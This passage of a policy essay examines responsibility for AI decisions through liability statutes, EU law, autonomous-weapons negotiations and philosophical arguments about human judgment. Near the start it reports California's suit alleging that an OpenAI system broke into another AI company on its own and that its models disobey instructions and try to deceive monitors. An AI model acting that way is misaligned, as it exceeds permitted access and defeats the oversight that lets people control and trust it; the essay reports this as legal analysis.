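The statute also bars only part of the excuse available to the maker of Matthias's elevators. The company could say that the elevators had changed their own parameters, and that nobody at the factory could therefore have predicted what they would do. AB 316 bars the first part as a defense, but it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, which covers the second. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude such evidence,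 and amendments of September 2025, described in the California Legislature's *AB 316*, clarified that it would not. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, including a lack of ordinary care in a negligence case. If the elevator company took care and nobody could have foreseen the half-hour wait, the executive would probably lose his case, just as he would have before 2026.

Foreseeability is likely to matter in California's suit against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16 over a July incident in which an OpenAI system broke into another AI company on its own. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the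 company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

Lawyers may dispute whether AB 316 applies, since it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff here is suing on behalf of the public. The harder question is how much OpenAI had to foresee. Presumably nobody predicted that a system would enter that particular company in that month. But courts in negligence cases usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and Bonta says that OpenAI's models fail to follow instructions and try to deceive the monitors watching them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has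 identified. That may help show that OpenAI was as careful as its competitors, but it also suggests that the danger was well known. Matthias thought unpredictability excused the makers of learning machines, but a court could decide that people who know their system is unpredictable should expect it to cause harm.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even when the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly counts software as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service on or after that date. The 1985 rules still govern older products, which would include the hospital authority's current system.

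A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, regardless of how well it does its job. The European Union states in an explanatory recital that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes, whereas Matthias had concluded the opposite about his elevators.

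Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. That defense fails if the defect comes from software still within their control, for example because they can send it updates. They can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defense under certain conditions.

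Proving a defect in an opaque system could be impossible for an ordinary claimant, so the directive helps her. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form she can understand. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, the causal link, or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

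Suppose a learning insulin pump gives a man far too much insulin, and neither he nor the manufacturer can work out why. He shows that a defect was probably to blame, the manufacturer cannot prove otherwise, and he receives compensation. This is a better result for him than he could expect from a rule that required proof of carelessness. But nobody has explained the overdose, and the court presumed a defect partly because the overdose was so hard to explain. A manufacturer that preferred not to reveal how its pump works could also withhold the evidence, accept the presumption and pay.

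So the directive can close a gap in liability without closing the gap in answerability. This may matter little for a faulty pump, since everyone agrees that the dose was wrong and engineers have good reason to look for the cause.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Claimants can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. They can also recover for the loss of data that they do not use professionally, and for damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for work. A recital adds that discrimination, infringements of privacy and pure economic loss should not by themselves trigger liability under the directive.

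Those exclusions cover many of the harms that bad value judgments cause. If software labels a man "suspicious" because of his skin color and a guard follows him around a station, he has suffered no injury that the directive covers. The same is true of a good applicant whom a recruiting system ranked too low to be interviewed. Other laws may help them. The directive leaves national rules on discrimination in place, for example. But employers have always been free to judge people badly in most respects, so an applicant who lost the job because the system misjudged what makes a good colleague may have no legal claim.

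### Keeping the decision with a person

Some lawmakers set a limit similar to Robbins's long before he did. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a decision on an automated profile of the person concerned if the decision involved assessing human behavior. The European Union adopted a broader rule in 1995. Explaining a draft of it in 1992, the European Commission worried that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". This is an argument from responsibility, but the Commission feared that people would neglect the responsibility they had, while Matthias thought they would have none.

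Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, replaced that rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed.

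In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed a loophole in the word "solely", which a company could otherwise try to exploit by having an employee sign each refusal. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that a person is entitled to an explanation of how the system used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

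This is much like rerunning the authority's ranking on an imaginary disease. A borrower would learn from it that she would have got the loan with half the debt, which is useful, and she could correct the debt figure if it was wrong. But nobody would have to defend giving debt so much weight.

The EU's AI Act takes a looser approach. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to make the decision. It also does not mention answerability, because its stated aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim would no longer justify oversight if oversight stopped reducing those risks, whereas a reason based on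 the need for someone to answer for decisions would still apply.

These duties do not yet apply. The first substantive amendment to the Act, which postponed them, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products as safety components. Apart from the delay, the human oversight obligation is unchanged for stand-alone systems, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Green's doubts about whether people can provide this oversight apply to this law as much as to the policies he studied.

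California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, goes further than either European rule. In health insurance, it prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary, and they must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. California law already required health plans to give clinical reasons for a refusal and to send the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

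This is close to what the argument for human judgment supports. "Medically necessary" is partly an evaluation, because someone has to decide how much benefit makes a treatment necessary. The law requires a person to make that evaluation and lets another doctor call to dispute it. A reviewer with a heavy caseload could still approve whatever the software suggested, but the doctor who called would have a fair chance of finding out.

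### Weapons that select their own targets

Diplomats have made the argument from responsibility most openly in talks about autonomous weapons. Under a guiding principle from UN talks in 2019, reprinted by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly stressed that people have a part to play when states use force, both so that someone is accountable and so that states comply with international law.

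On November 21, 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to have rules on autonomous weapons drafted. Government experts will write an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. States disagree partly about responsibility gaps. The chair of the expert group told Reuters in March that some states consider existing law sufficient, while others want new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps in the law of war, which places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

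The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons, gives two reasons for keeping people involved. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the weapons are used lawfully. In a separate section, it says that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons because responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

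But the draft would still let weapons choose individual targets. It defines them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks. People would control them by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A person would also have to assess the legal obligations. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during operation, which would remove much of what troubled Matthias.

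Under such rules an officer could answer for the limits she set. But she might not be able to say why the weapon attacked one truck and spared another, much as the hospital authority's director can defend the policy but not the verdict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addresses part of this problem in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which asks states to keep a requirement in a later draft that the weapons' operation be traceable and explainable. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they might attack soldiers who are surrendering, as in Sparrow's example. It objects to the unlawful killing itself, though, so its objection would stand even if an officer could be put on trial.

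Nobody in these talks seems to want responsibility to pass to machines. In September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia's delegate welcomed the fact that the latest draft retained human responsibility and accountability. Making that principle work is harder, and SIPRI (2022) observed that the debate had paid little attention to how anyone would hold people responsible in practice. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. On that view, declaring an officer responsible achieves little unless the other rules give her enough control to actually be responsible.

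### What the patient would get

In California, the woman with the rare disease could sue the hospital authority for damages, and AB 316 would prevent the authority from arguing that the ranking system had acted on its own. She would still have to show that the authority was careless and that she would otherwise have received the treatment. Public bodies also often have some immunity from lawsuits over how they spend a limited budget.

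If the authority bought a new system in the European Union next year, she might be able to bring a claim against its manufacturer under the directive. Her worsening health could count as personal injury. But she would have to prove that the ranking was defective, and a low rank alone would not prove this, since every ranking puts something near the bottom. Her best chance would be to show an obvious error, such as marking down diseases because their files contained little information, and the disclosure rules might help her find one. If the system had instead given too little weight to a lack of alternatives, a court would have to decide how much weight that deserves before it could call the ranking defective, and judges would be reluctant to set health priorities under a product safety law.

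Suppose she wins anyway. The money might pay for her treatment, and she might reasonably prefer it to any letter. But she had asked who decided against her and why, and a defendant can settle such a case without admitting anything. The authority could even budget for a few settlements a year and keep using the ranking. In Kiener's lorry driver example, too, compensation is separate from answering for the harm, because the driver's insurer could compensate the child's parents in full and they would still want to hear from him.

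A liability lawsuit can sometimes produce answers as well as money. Witnesses have to testify, the parties have to hand over documents, and a judge may order a defendant to change its conduct, as Bonta is asking the court to do in the OpenAI case. But these are side effects, available only to people whose harm the law recognizes and who can afford to sue.

Most laws that keep decisions with people don't cover the patient. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns automated decisions that use a person's data. The authority's system ranks treatments without any information about her, so it could refuse her before anyone at the authority had heard of her. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for healthcare services. The authority could argue that its system evaluates treatments rather than people's eligibility. Even if it lost, she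 would gain an overseer who could reverse the output but might know nothing about why her disease ranked so low.

California's rule about physicians would not help her much either, even if it applied to public funders. A doctor could agree that her treatment was medically necessary, but the authority has never denied that she needs it. It refused her because it judged that other patients' needs came first.

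All three laws protect people from automated decisions about their own cases. The funding system applies a value judgment to whole groups of patients in advance, and the individual refusals then follow almost automatically. A person could review every refusal without reconsidering that judgment.

The law helps a patient refused treatment most when the public body that refused her has a duty to give reasons, as English health bodies do for many refusals. She can then demand those reasons without proving injury, and a court can review the decision. In 2006 the Court of Appeal in England heard the case of Ann Marie Rogers, whom the Swindon Primary Care Trust had refused the breast cancer drug Herceptin. The trust funded the drug only for exceptional patients but said that cost was not the reason. The judges found no rational basis for preferring one eligible patient to another on those terms,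 and they ruled the policy unlawful. They did not decide how important breast cancer treatment was compared with other care, and they left the trust to adopt a policy it could defend.

Judges in such cases generally check that a decision is lawful and rational and leave the priorities to the authority, so the patient might win and then be refused again with better arguments. But the authority would have to state the considerations behind the ranking, and paying her would not satisfy the court. If nobody at the authority could state them, it would have to decide another way, perhaps by asking the panel to come back.

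## Whether the argument survives AI that judges better than people

Bringing the panel back would be hard to defend if it made worse decisions than the ranking. The patient wants an answer, but she and everyone else who depends on the authority also want it to decide well. A good enough system might do that more often than the three-person panel.

### A right to a better decision

Some lawyers think people should have a legal right to have a human decide their case. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examined four grounds for such a right. Humans might decide more accurately than machines. People might have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in giving their own reasons. Machines might fail to reason properly or to treat people as individuals. Relying on machines might also harm society more widely, for example by concentrating power. Huq concluded that none of these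 supports a general right, and proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

Cary Coglianese, another law professor, praised this conclusion in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). The better-decision argument, as others now call it, holds that the state owes people the best decision available, whether a human or a machine makes it.

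It is persuasive when the question is one of fact. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018, under pressure from residents, gave up a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. After people took over the decisions, the city found bad pipes far less often. He also cites a study of domestic violence cases that estimated replacing judges' release decisions with machine forecasts could cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%. People in both examples gain little from having a human make the mistakes.

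Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms "are not yet prepared to make", and may never be. They add that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. The hospital authority could have this problem, since its data include months of life but may not record the lack of any other treatment. But the objection is limited, because "not yet" leaves open what people should do once machines are ready.

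Huq would not have handed the ranking to a machine, because he excludes decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". Coglianese reports a similar exception for fundamental value choices. The best-known version of the better-decision argument therefore agrees with the argument for human judgment on this point. But Huq's reason was technical. He thought machine learning was good at forecasts but could not make moral decisions, and he expected adjudication to stay with people "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that the exception still holds now that language models can imitate moral reasoning. If it doesn't, anyone who wants to keep value judgments with people must explain why a patient should have to accept a worse decision.

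### What an answer is for

An official who may have to defend a decision has a reason to think before making it. This reason matters less as errors become rarer, and much of the care a system needs comes before any verdict, when engineers choose the data and test the results. But new drugs arrive and prices change, so a system that was right 97% of the time last year may do worse next year if nobody expects to be asked about its decisions.

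Less compensation is also owed, because there are fewer people to pay. But the remaining victims may find it harder to be believed. If 8% of refusals are wrong and people complain at random, about one complaint in twelve is justified. At 3%, it is about one in 33, and a clerk who has rejected thirty baseless complaints will probably not read the next one closely.

Answers also help people correct mistakes. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq would respond to such cases by improving the machine, which helps everyone, not only those who find a conscientious person. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* adds that individual appeals can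 increase the number of errors. If most of the parents who contest their children's low grades are wealthy, and the grades were right, fallible human reviewers may replace accurate grades with inflated ones. The article therefore recommends that reviewers examine the system's overall performance as well as single cases.

This works for mistakes that people can measure against an agreed standard, but the standard itself may be wrong. A system that applied the authority's current priorities perfectly would make no errors by that measure, even after everyone had come to think the priorities unjust. Huq recognizes this problem. He notes that human decision makers can leave the law's aims partly unspecified, which allows those aims to change over time, and that a liberal democracy has good reason to want somewhere for people to second-guess authority. He thinks a political system can provide this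 without having a person decide each case. He is right, but somebody still has to notice that the priorities are wrong, and letters from refused patients are one way an authority finds out. The authority needs those letters just as much when the system makes few errors, and perhaps more, because staff then see little reason to doubt the system.

When a decision has wronged someone, answering for it acknowledges the wrong. Kiener's lorry driver owes the child's parents an explanation, and he would owe them one just as much if he were the safest driver in the country. Better judgment by AI would therefore reduce the number of victims without weakening any victim's claim to an answer.

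The concern about legitimacy applies even when the decision is correct. The patient has to live with the refusal either way, and being able to question the people who made it may be part of the reason she should accept it. In a footnote, Huq discusses a similar view held by the legal scholar T. R. S. Allan, who connects citizens' participation in legal proceedings with the law's moral claim to their allegiance. Huq does not find this view compelling, but says he is not sure he can fully answer it.

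Coglianese points out that officials often decide without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. But a police officer who gave no reason usually had one, and a lawyer can later ask for it in court. There may be nobody who has the reasons for the authority's ranking. Coglianese expects people to care less about this in time, and perhaps to demand machine decisions. He mentions eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But eBay's customers can shop elsewhere if they dislike how it treats them, whereas the patient has only one hospital authority.

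### Counting unanswered errors

An example with invented numbers shows how much falling error rates matter. Suppose a panel makes 10,000 funding decisions, gets 8% of them wrong and cannot explain 10% of its errors to the people they affect. That is 800 errors, 80 of them unexplained. A learning system making the same number of decisions gets 3% wrong but leaves 80% of its errors unexplained, which is 300 errors, 240 of them unexplained. The system makes 500 fewer errors than the panel but leaves 160 more errors unexplained.

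Suppose that an unanswered error does extra harm equal to *k* ordinary errors. The panel's total harm is then 800 + 80*k* and the system's is 300 + 240*k*, so the panel does less harm only if *k* is greater than 3.125. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate systems that still leave 80% of their errors unanswered.

| Decision maker | Errors | Unanswered errors | Panel is better if *k* exceeds |
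|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 8% wrong | 800 | 80 | |
| System, 3% wrong | 300 | 240 | 3.125 |
| System, 2% wrong | 200 | 160 | 7.5 |
| System, 1.5% wrong | 150 | 120 | 16.25 |
| System, 1% wrong | 100 | 80 | never |
| System, 0.5% wrong | 50 | 40 | never |

Even the first threshold is high. Anyone who prefers the panel must believe that leaving a wronged person without an answer adds more than three times the harm of the wrong itself. That is hard to believe when a patient will die without her treatment, but easier when a teacher falsely accuses a student of cheating on a minor test, because the lost marks matter little compared with the insult. Once the system's error rate falls below 1%, it leaves fewer people with an unanswered grievance than the panel does, and no value of *k* favors the panel.

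The count leaves out some things that could favor the panel. It gives every error the same weight, but 300 errors that all fall on people with rare diseases may be worse than 800 scattered ones. Huq regards this as a question of equality rather than accuracy, and notes that people can distribute their errors just as unfairly. Huq also observes that machines make it cheaper for the state to use its powers, so a body that used to make 10,000 decisions a year might start making 100,000. At a 3% error rate, it would make 3,000 errors, nearly four times the panel's 800.

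Neither point changes the general result, because a sufficiently accurate system would overcome both. If the problem with machines is that they do wrongs for which nobody answers, better machines reduce it, much as they close the control gaps that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe. For example, if Matthias's learning elevators stranded an executive once in a century, hardly anyone would give them up in order to have someone to blame.

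### When the decision is right

The argument for human judgment also covers correct refusals, because its first premise requires an answer whether or not the decision was a mistake. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are refusals, and the panel leaves 10% of people without an answer while the system leaves 80%, whether the refusals are right or wrong. The panel then leaves 1,000 people without an answer and the system leaves 8,000, no matter how accurate the system becomes.

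Greater accuracy can prevent at most the 800 errors that the panel makes. A perfect system would spare those 800 people but leave 7,000 more without an answer, or 8.75 for each error prevented. Anyone who thinks it worse to leave eight people without an answer than to refuse one person wrongly should therefore keep the panel, however accurate AI becomes. So this version of the argument can survive better AI, provided that a correct decision harms a person when nobody answers for it.

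Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a case of this kind against autonomous weapons in 2015, seeking objections that better engineering could not remove. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a blog post about their article, discusses one based on the idea that morality cannot be codified. If moral judgment does not consist in following rules, they argue, a computer cannot exercise it by following rules. The post finds the case weaker than they might like because it relies on disputed assumptions about metaphysics and ethics. The objection also seems less pressing for systems that learn from examples than for systems programmed with explicit rules.

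Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection would apply even to a machine whose moral decisions were as good as a person's. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, summarizes the objection as the claim that deploying such a machine would still be wrong because it cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser ask readers to imagine a racist soldier who kills only people he may lawfully kill but does it out of hatred, and a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons. Both may hit exactly the targets a decent soldier would, yet most people would be uneasy about an army that made a policy of sending them. A machine resembles the sociopath because it does not grasp why some people are legitimate targets and others are not.

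They call this a strong reason against such weapons, but one that other considerations can outweigh, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In one of their own cases, the objection applies to an autonomous landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because it would choose whom to kill, but not to an ordinary landmine that kills whoever steps on it. They accept that sparing civilians counts in favor of the autonomous mine and has to be weighed against the objection. It is hard to see how the ordinary mine could be the better choice for anyone who lives near the minefield.

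Sparrow argues similarly in *Robots and Respect*, the article that prompted the reply of the same name. He grants that the case for letting weapons choose targets, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually admit, but he still defends the intuition that something is wrong with letting them do so.

Real soldiers also fall short of the ideal. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The same could be said of the panel. A member who despised drug users might vote against treating a disease common among them, while a ranking system would have no such motive. But a system trained on that member's votes could learn to rank the disease near the bottom, and patients would then be harmed by the member's prejudice without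 anyone being able to find the person who held it.

The objection is also harder to apply to the authority than to a weapon, because an official still carries out each refusal and has her own reasons. If she follows the ranking because she believes it treats patients more fairly than she could, she is acting out of concern for patients, just as a father who follows a wiser friend's advice about his daughter still acts for his daughter's sake. The objection seems to rule out only deferring to the system for a bad reason, such as to get home earlier.

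### Someone to bear the weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that some decisions wrong a person even if every human expert would agree with them. Her examples include a life sentence and a denial of coverage for life-saving treatment. She holds that the people affected deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their life and who tells them about it. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision, and she regards it as part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which means taking seriously that someone is a person. She distinguishes this from responsibility gaps because most writing on those gaps concerns errors and bad outcomes.

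This describes well what the woman in the funding case lost when the authority stopped using the panel. The members may have refused people like her, but they knew they were refusing people. Susienka adds that the decision makers lose something too, because people who hand over their hardest decisions get less practice in making them and play a smaller part in running their own society.

Huq would reply that human attention can be degrading. A welfare applicant may have to watch a powerful stranger who dislikes her assess her failings in a few minutes. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might sometimes respect her dignity more. Panel members who skim a file between meetings do not bear much of the decision's moral weight either. Susienka's argument therefore supports a good panel over a machine, but it does not show that a hurried or contemptuous panel is better than a machine.

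The argument faces a harder test if leaving decisions to people means that more of them are wrong. Suppose the woman, while still healthy, could choose who would one day decide about her treatment. One option is a panel that takes her seriously and has an 8% chance of deciding wrongly, and the other is a system that takes nobody seriously and has a 3% chance. If her life may depend on it, she would probably choose the system. And if the authority owes her the panel's attention, she should be able to give it up for a better chance of living. Susienka could reply that people give up many things they have a right to when their lives are at stake, so her choice is weak evidence of what people are owed. That is a fair reply, but it does not show that the authority should refuse her the exchange.

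Susienka limits her claim to some high-stakes decisions, and wants the public to debate which ones. But higher stakes make it more important both that someone takes the decision seriously and that the decision is right. In the invented example, keeping the panel leads to 500 additional errors. People might reasonably accept these in order to deal with a person who listens if the errors are about who receives a slightly more comfortable wheelchair, but respect for patients can hardly require wrong refusals of life-saving treatment.

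Her point about the decision makers does not depend on what patients would choose. A society could address much of it by leaving enough other hard decisions to people, as Danaher recommends for tragic choices.

### Uncertainty about what is right

All these comparisons depend on counting errors, but as Robbins argues, nobody can do that for value judgments. Anyone who says that the system ranks diseases better than the panel did must already know something about how they ought to be ranked.

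Cox calls this difficulty normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain even when all the facts are known. The authority might know exactly how many months each treatment adds, what it costs and who will need it, and still not know how much to favor patients who have no alternative. Cox distinguishes this from the difficulty of getting a machine to do what people want, using an example from a children's television show. Some children tell a robot to make sure that they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts the children in the trash. Unlike the authority, which does not know what to want, the children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction.

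Cox argues that normative uncertainty undermines the case for human decision makers as well as the case for machines. People who object to opaque machines usually want the reasons given for a decision to be the ones that actually produced it. In Cox's example, a judge must decide whether someone whose body was used to save other people can claim damages. One theory of the law treats public necessity as a complete defense, while the other rejects that defense when the claimant was used as a mere means. The judge thinks the theories are equally likely to be right, and each implies that ruling the other way would be a serious and obvious mistake, so it is rational for him to flip a coin.

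The judge cannot mention the coin in his opinion, however. The two theories agree only that the case is not a toss-up, so a ruling that gave the coin as its reason would be wrong on both. He therefore writes an opinion that sets out the winning theory and leaves out the coin. Cox thinks the same happens in less evenly balanced cases, whenever a judge resolves the uncertainty by a method he could not mention in the opinion without defeating it. If even a conscientious judge does not give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, that demand is no reason to prefer judges.

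That is a problem for anyone who assumes that human decisions come with complete and honest reasons. It is less of a problem for the argument for human judgment, which requires someone who has weighed the considerations and can defend or change the verdict. Cox's judge has weighed the considerations, including those for the losing side, and could reconsider if a lawyer showed him something new. The funding panel also has more freedom than a judge, whose opinion may bind other courts. It could write to the patient that the members were divided about her disease and that the vote might have gone the other way. Many patients would find such a letter painful, but it would be true, and it would tell the patient which considerations to press if she asked the panel to reconsider.

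### What a better machine would have to know

Cox's objection to the better-decision argument is that a promise of a better decision is little comfort to people who do not know what "better" is. Engineers usually deal with this by picking the most plausible standard and building the system around it. Cox calls that a mistake, even if the standard is the one most likely to be right.

The funding case shows why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the authority thinks there is a 70% chance that it should simply maximize health, and a 30% chance that patients with no alternative have a much stronger claim. Funding the rare disease would do 1 unit of moral harm if the first view is right, and refusing would do 10 if the second is right. The expected harm is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for funding and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for refusing. The authority should therefore fund the treatment, even though it thinks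 the view against funding is more likely to be right, while a system built to maximize health would always refuse.

The calculation assumes that the authority can measure both kinds of harm on the same scale. Cox warns that moral and legal theories often lack a common scale, and some do not measure degrees of wrongness, so nobody has a general method for acting under this kind of uncertainty. But ignoring the less likely view can be a mistake even without a common scale. If one theory permits the authority to fund either treatment A or treatment B, and the other permits only A, then only funding A is acceptable under both. A system that follows only the first theory may choose B.

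People make this mistake too. A panel chair with a firm theory about rare diseases might apply it for twenty years. Cox instead asks how much to settle at once, which Cox calls the scope of choice. Choosing a weekly meal plan, for example, has a wider scope than ordering each dish separately. A machine with a fixed goal settles many cases in advance. That suits driving, where even people need rules they can follow without thinking, such as not swerving for squirrels. It suits courts less well, because courts exist to decide hard cases, and a new case may reveal a consideration that nobody had thought of. The authority's ranking is closer to the meal plan because it settles many treatments at once, whereas the panel could consider one treatment at a time.

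A better machine need not have a fixed goal, though. Cox describes research on systems that are uncertain about what people want, and that proceed cautiously or ask questions when unsure. Such a system could rank the easy cases and return the doubtful ones to the panel. It might also avoid the error in the example above by giving some weight to the possibility that patients without alternatives have a special claim. Cox's objection is therefore strongest against machines that pursue a single goal with complete confidence, and it does not show that people should make all value judgments themselves.

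### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some choices have no right answer, whereas uncertainty suggests that there is one nobody has found. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a hard choice as one in which people can compare the options, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She says that such options are on a par. Each is typically better in some respects, and their overall value is similar. Becoming a physician and becoming an architect may be on a par.

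A common test of whether two options are equal or on a par is to improve one slightly. If two jobs were equal, a small bonus would make one the better choice. If they are on a par, a person can learn of the bonus and still not think it decides the matter. Two treatments could be on a par if one restores the sight of a few children and the other relieves the pain of many old people. Making one 1% cheaper would not settle which should come first.

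Chang holds that it is permissible to flip a coin when people are uncertain, when they cannot compare the options at all, or when a concept involved is too vague to decide between them. In hard choices, she says, nothing about how the options relate to one another makes flipping a coin permissible. There might be some outside reason to do it, such as saving time. She thinks machines that choose for people are already here and will spread. She does not conclude that they should never do so, but wants engineers to design them to recognize hard choices and bring in people at that point.

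If she is right, even a system with complete information about both treatments could not determine which one to fund, because neither is the better choice. The authority could not defend using the system for such questions by saying that it was more accurate than the panel, since there would be no right answer to measure accuracy against. It would matter more who made the choice and whether they were prepared to stand by it.

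This is probably the best reason to think that the argument for human judgment can survive machines that judge better than people, but it applies to fewer cases than the argument was meant to cover. Some philosophers deny that options can be on a par, and explain the same cases by vagueness or ignorance. Even if parity exists, most decisions on a funding list may not involve it. Oregon's commissioners could see that serious illnesses should come before crooked teeth without making a deep choice between values. People can also make a hard choice once, publish it as a weight or rule, and leave a computer to apply it.

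### Following what people want

An AI that tracked people's preferences closely enough might seem to settle all this. Suppose the authority's next system could forecast almost perfectly how each resident would rank any two treatments, and updated its forecasts every day. Nobody could then complain that the ranking didn't reflect the preferences of the people it served. The ranking would also respond to argument in a way, because if the patient persuaded enough residents that her disease deserved more money, its treatment would move up the list.

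However, preferences are a poor guide to what is better. Cox writes that the preferences people's behavior reveals often do not match the goals they consciously choose, let alone the goals they should have, and cites weekly reports of smartphone use as evidence. A resident might say that rare diseases deserve more money, vote against the tax that would pay for it, and give a different answer next month. A perfect forecast would reproduce these inconsistencies. To turn the forecast into a ranking, someone would have to decide whether to follow the resident's words, vote or considered opinion.

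The authority would also have to decide how to weigh different people's preferences against each other. If a hundred thousand residents would each slightly prefer shorter waits for minor operations, and forty people will die without a drug, their preferences alone do not determine who should come first. A simple majority vote would favor the operations, while a rule that gave more weight to stronger preferences might favor the drug. Choosing between these rules is a value judgment about fairness that cannot be settled by forecasting, although the authority could make it openly and explain it to anyone who asked.

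Hard choices cause a further problem, because people may not have a preference until they choose. Someone who cannot decide between medicine and architecture does not yet want one more than the other, and may come to care about buildings by committing to architecture. A community that has never discussed how to weigh a few children's sight against many old people's pain may be in the same position. The system could predict what residents would say if they were forced to answer before discussing it, but their answers might only be guesses.

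It could ask them instead, like the cautious systems that Cox describes. The authority might invite a few dozen residents to consider the two treatments, hear from the patient and from people with the more common disease, then vote and give their reasons. The system could give them the relevant facts and point out contradictions in what they said. The residents would then have made the judgment, and the patient could ask them about it.
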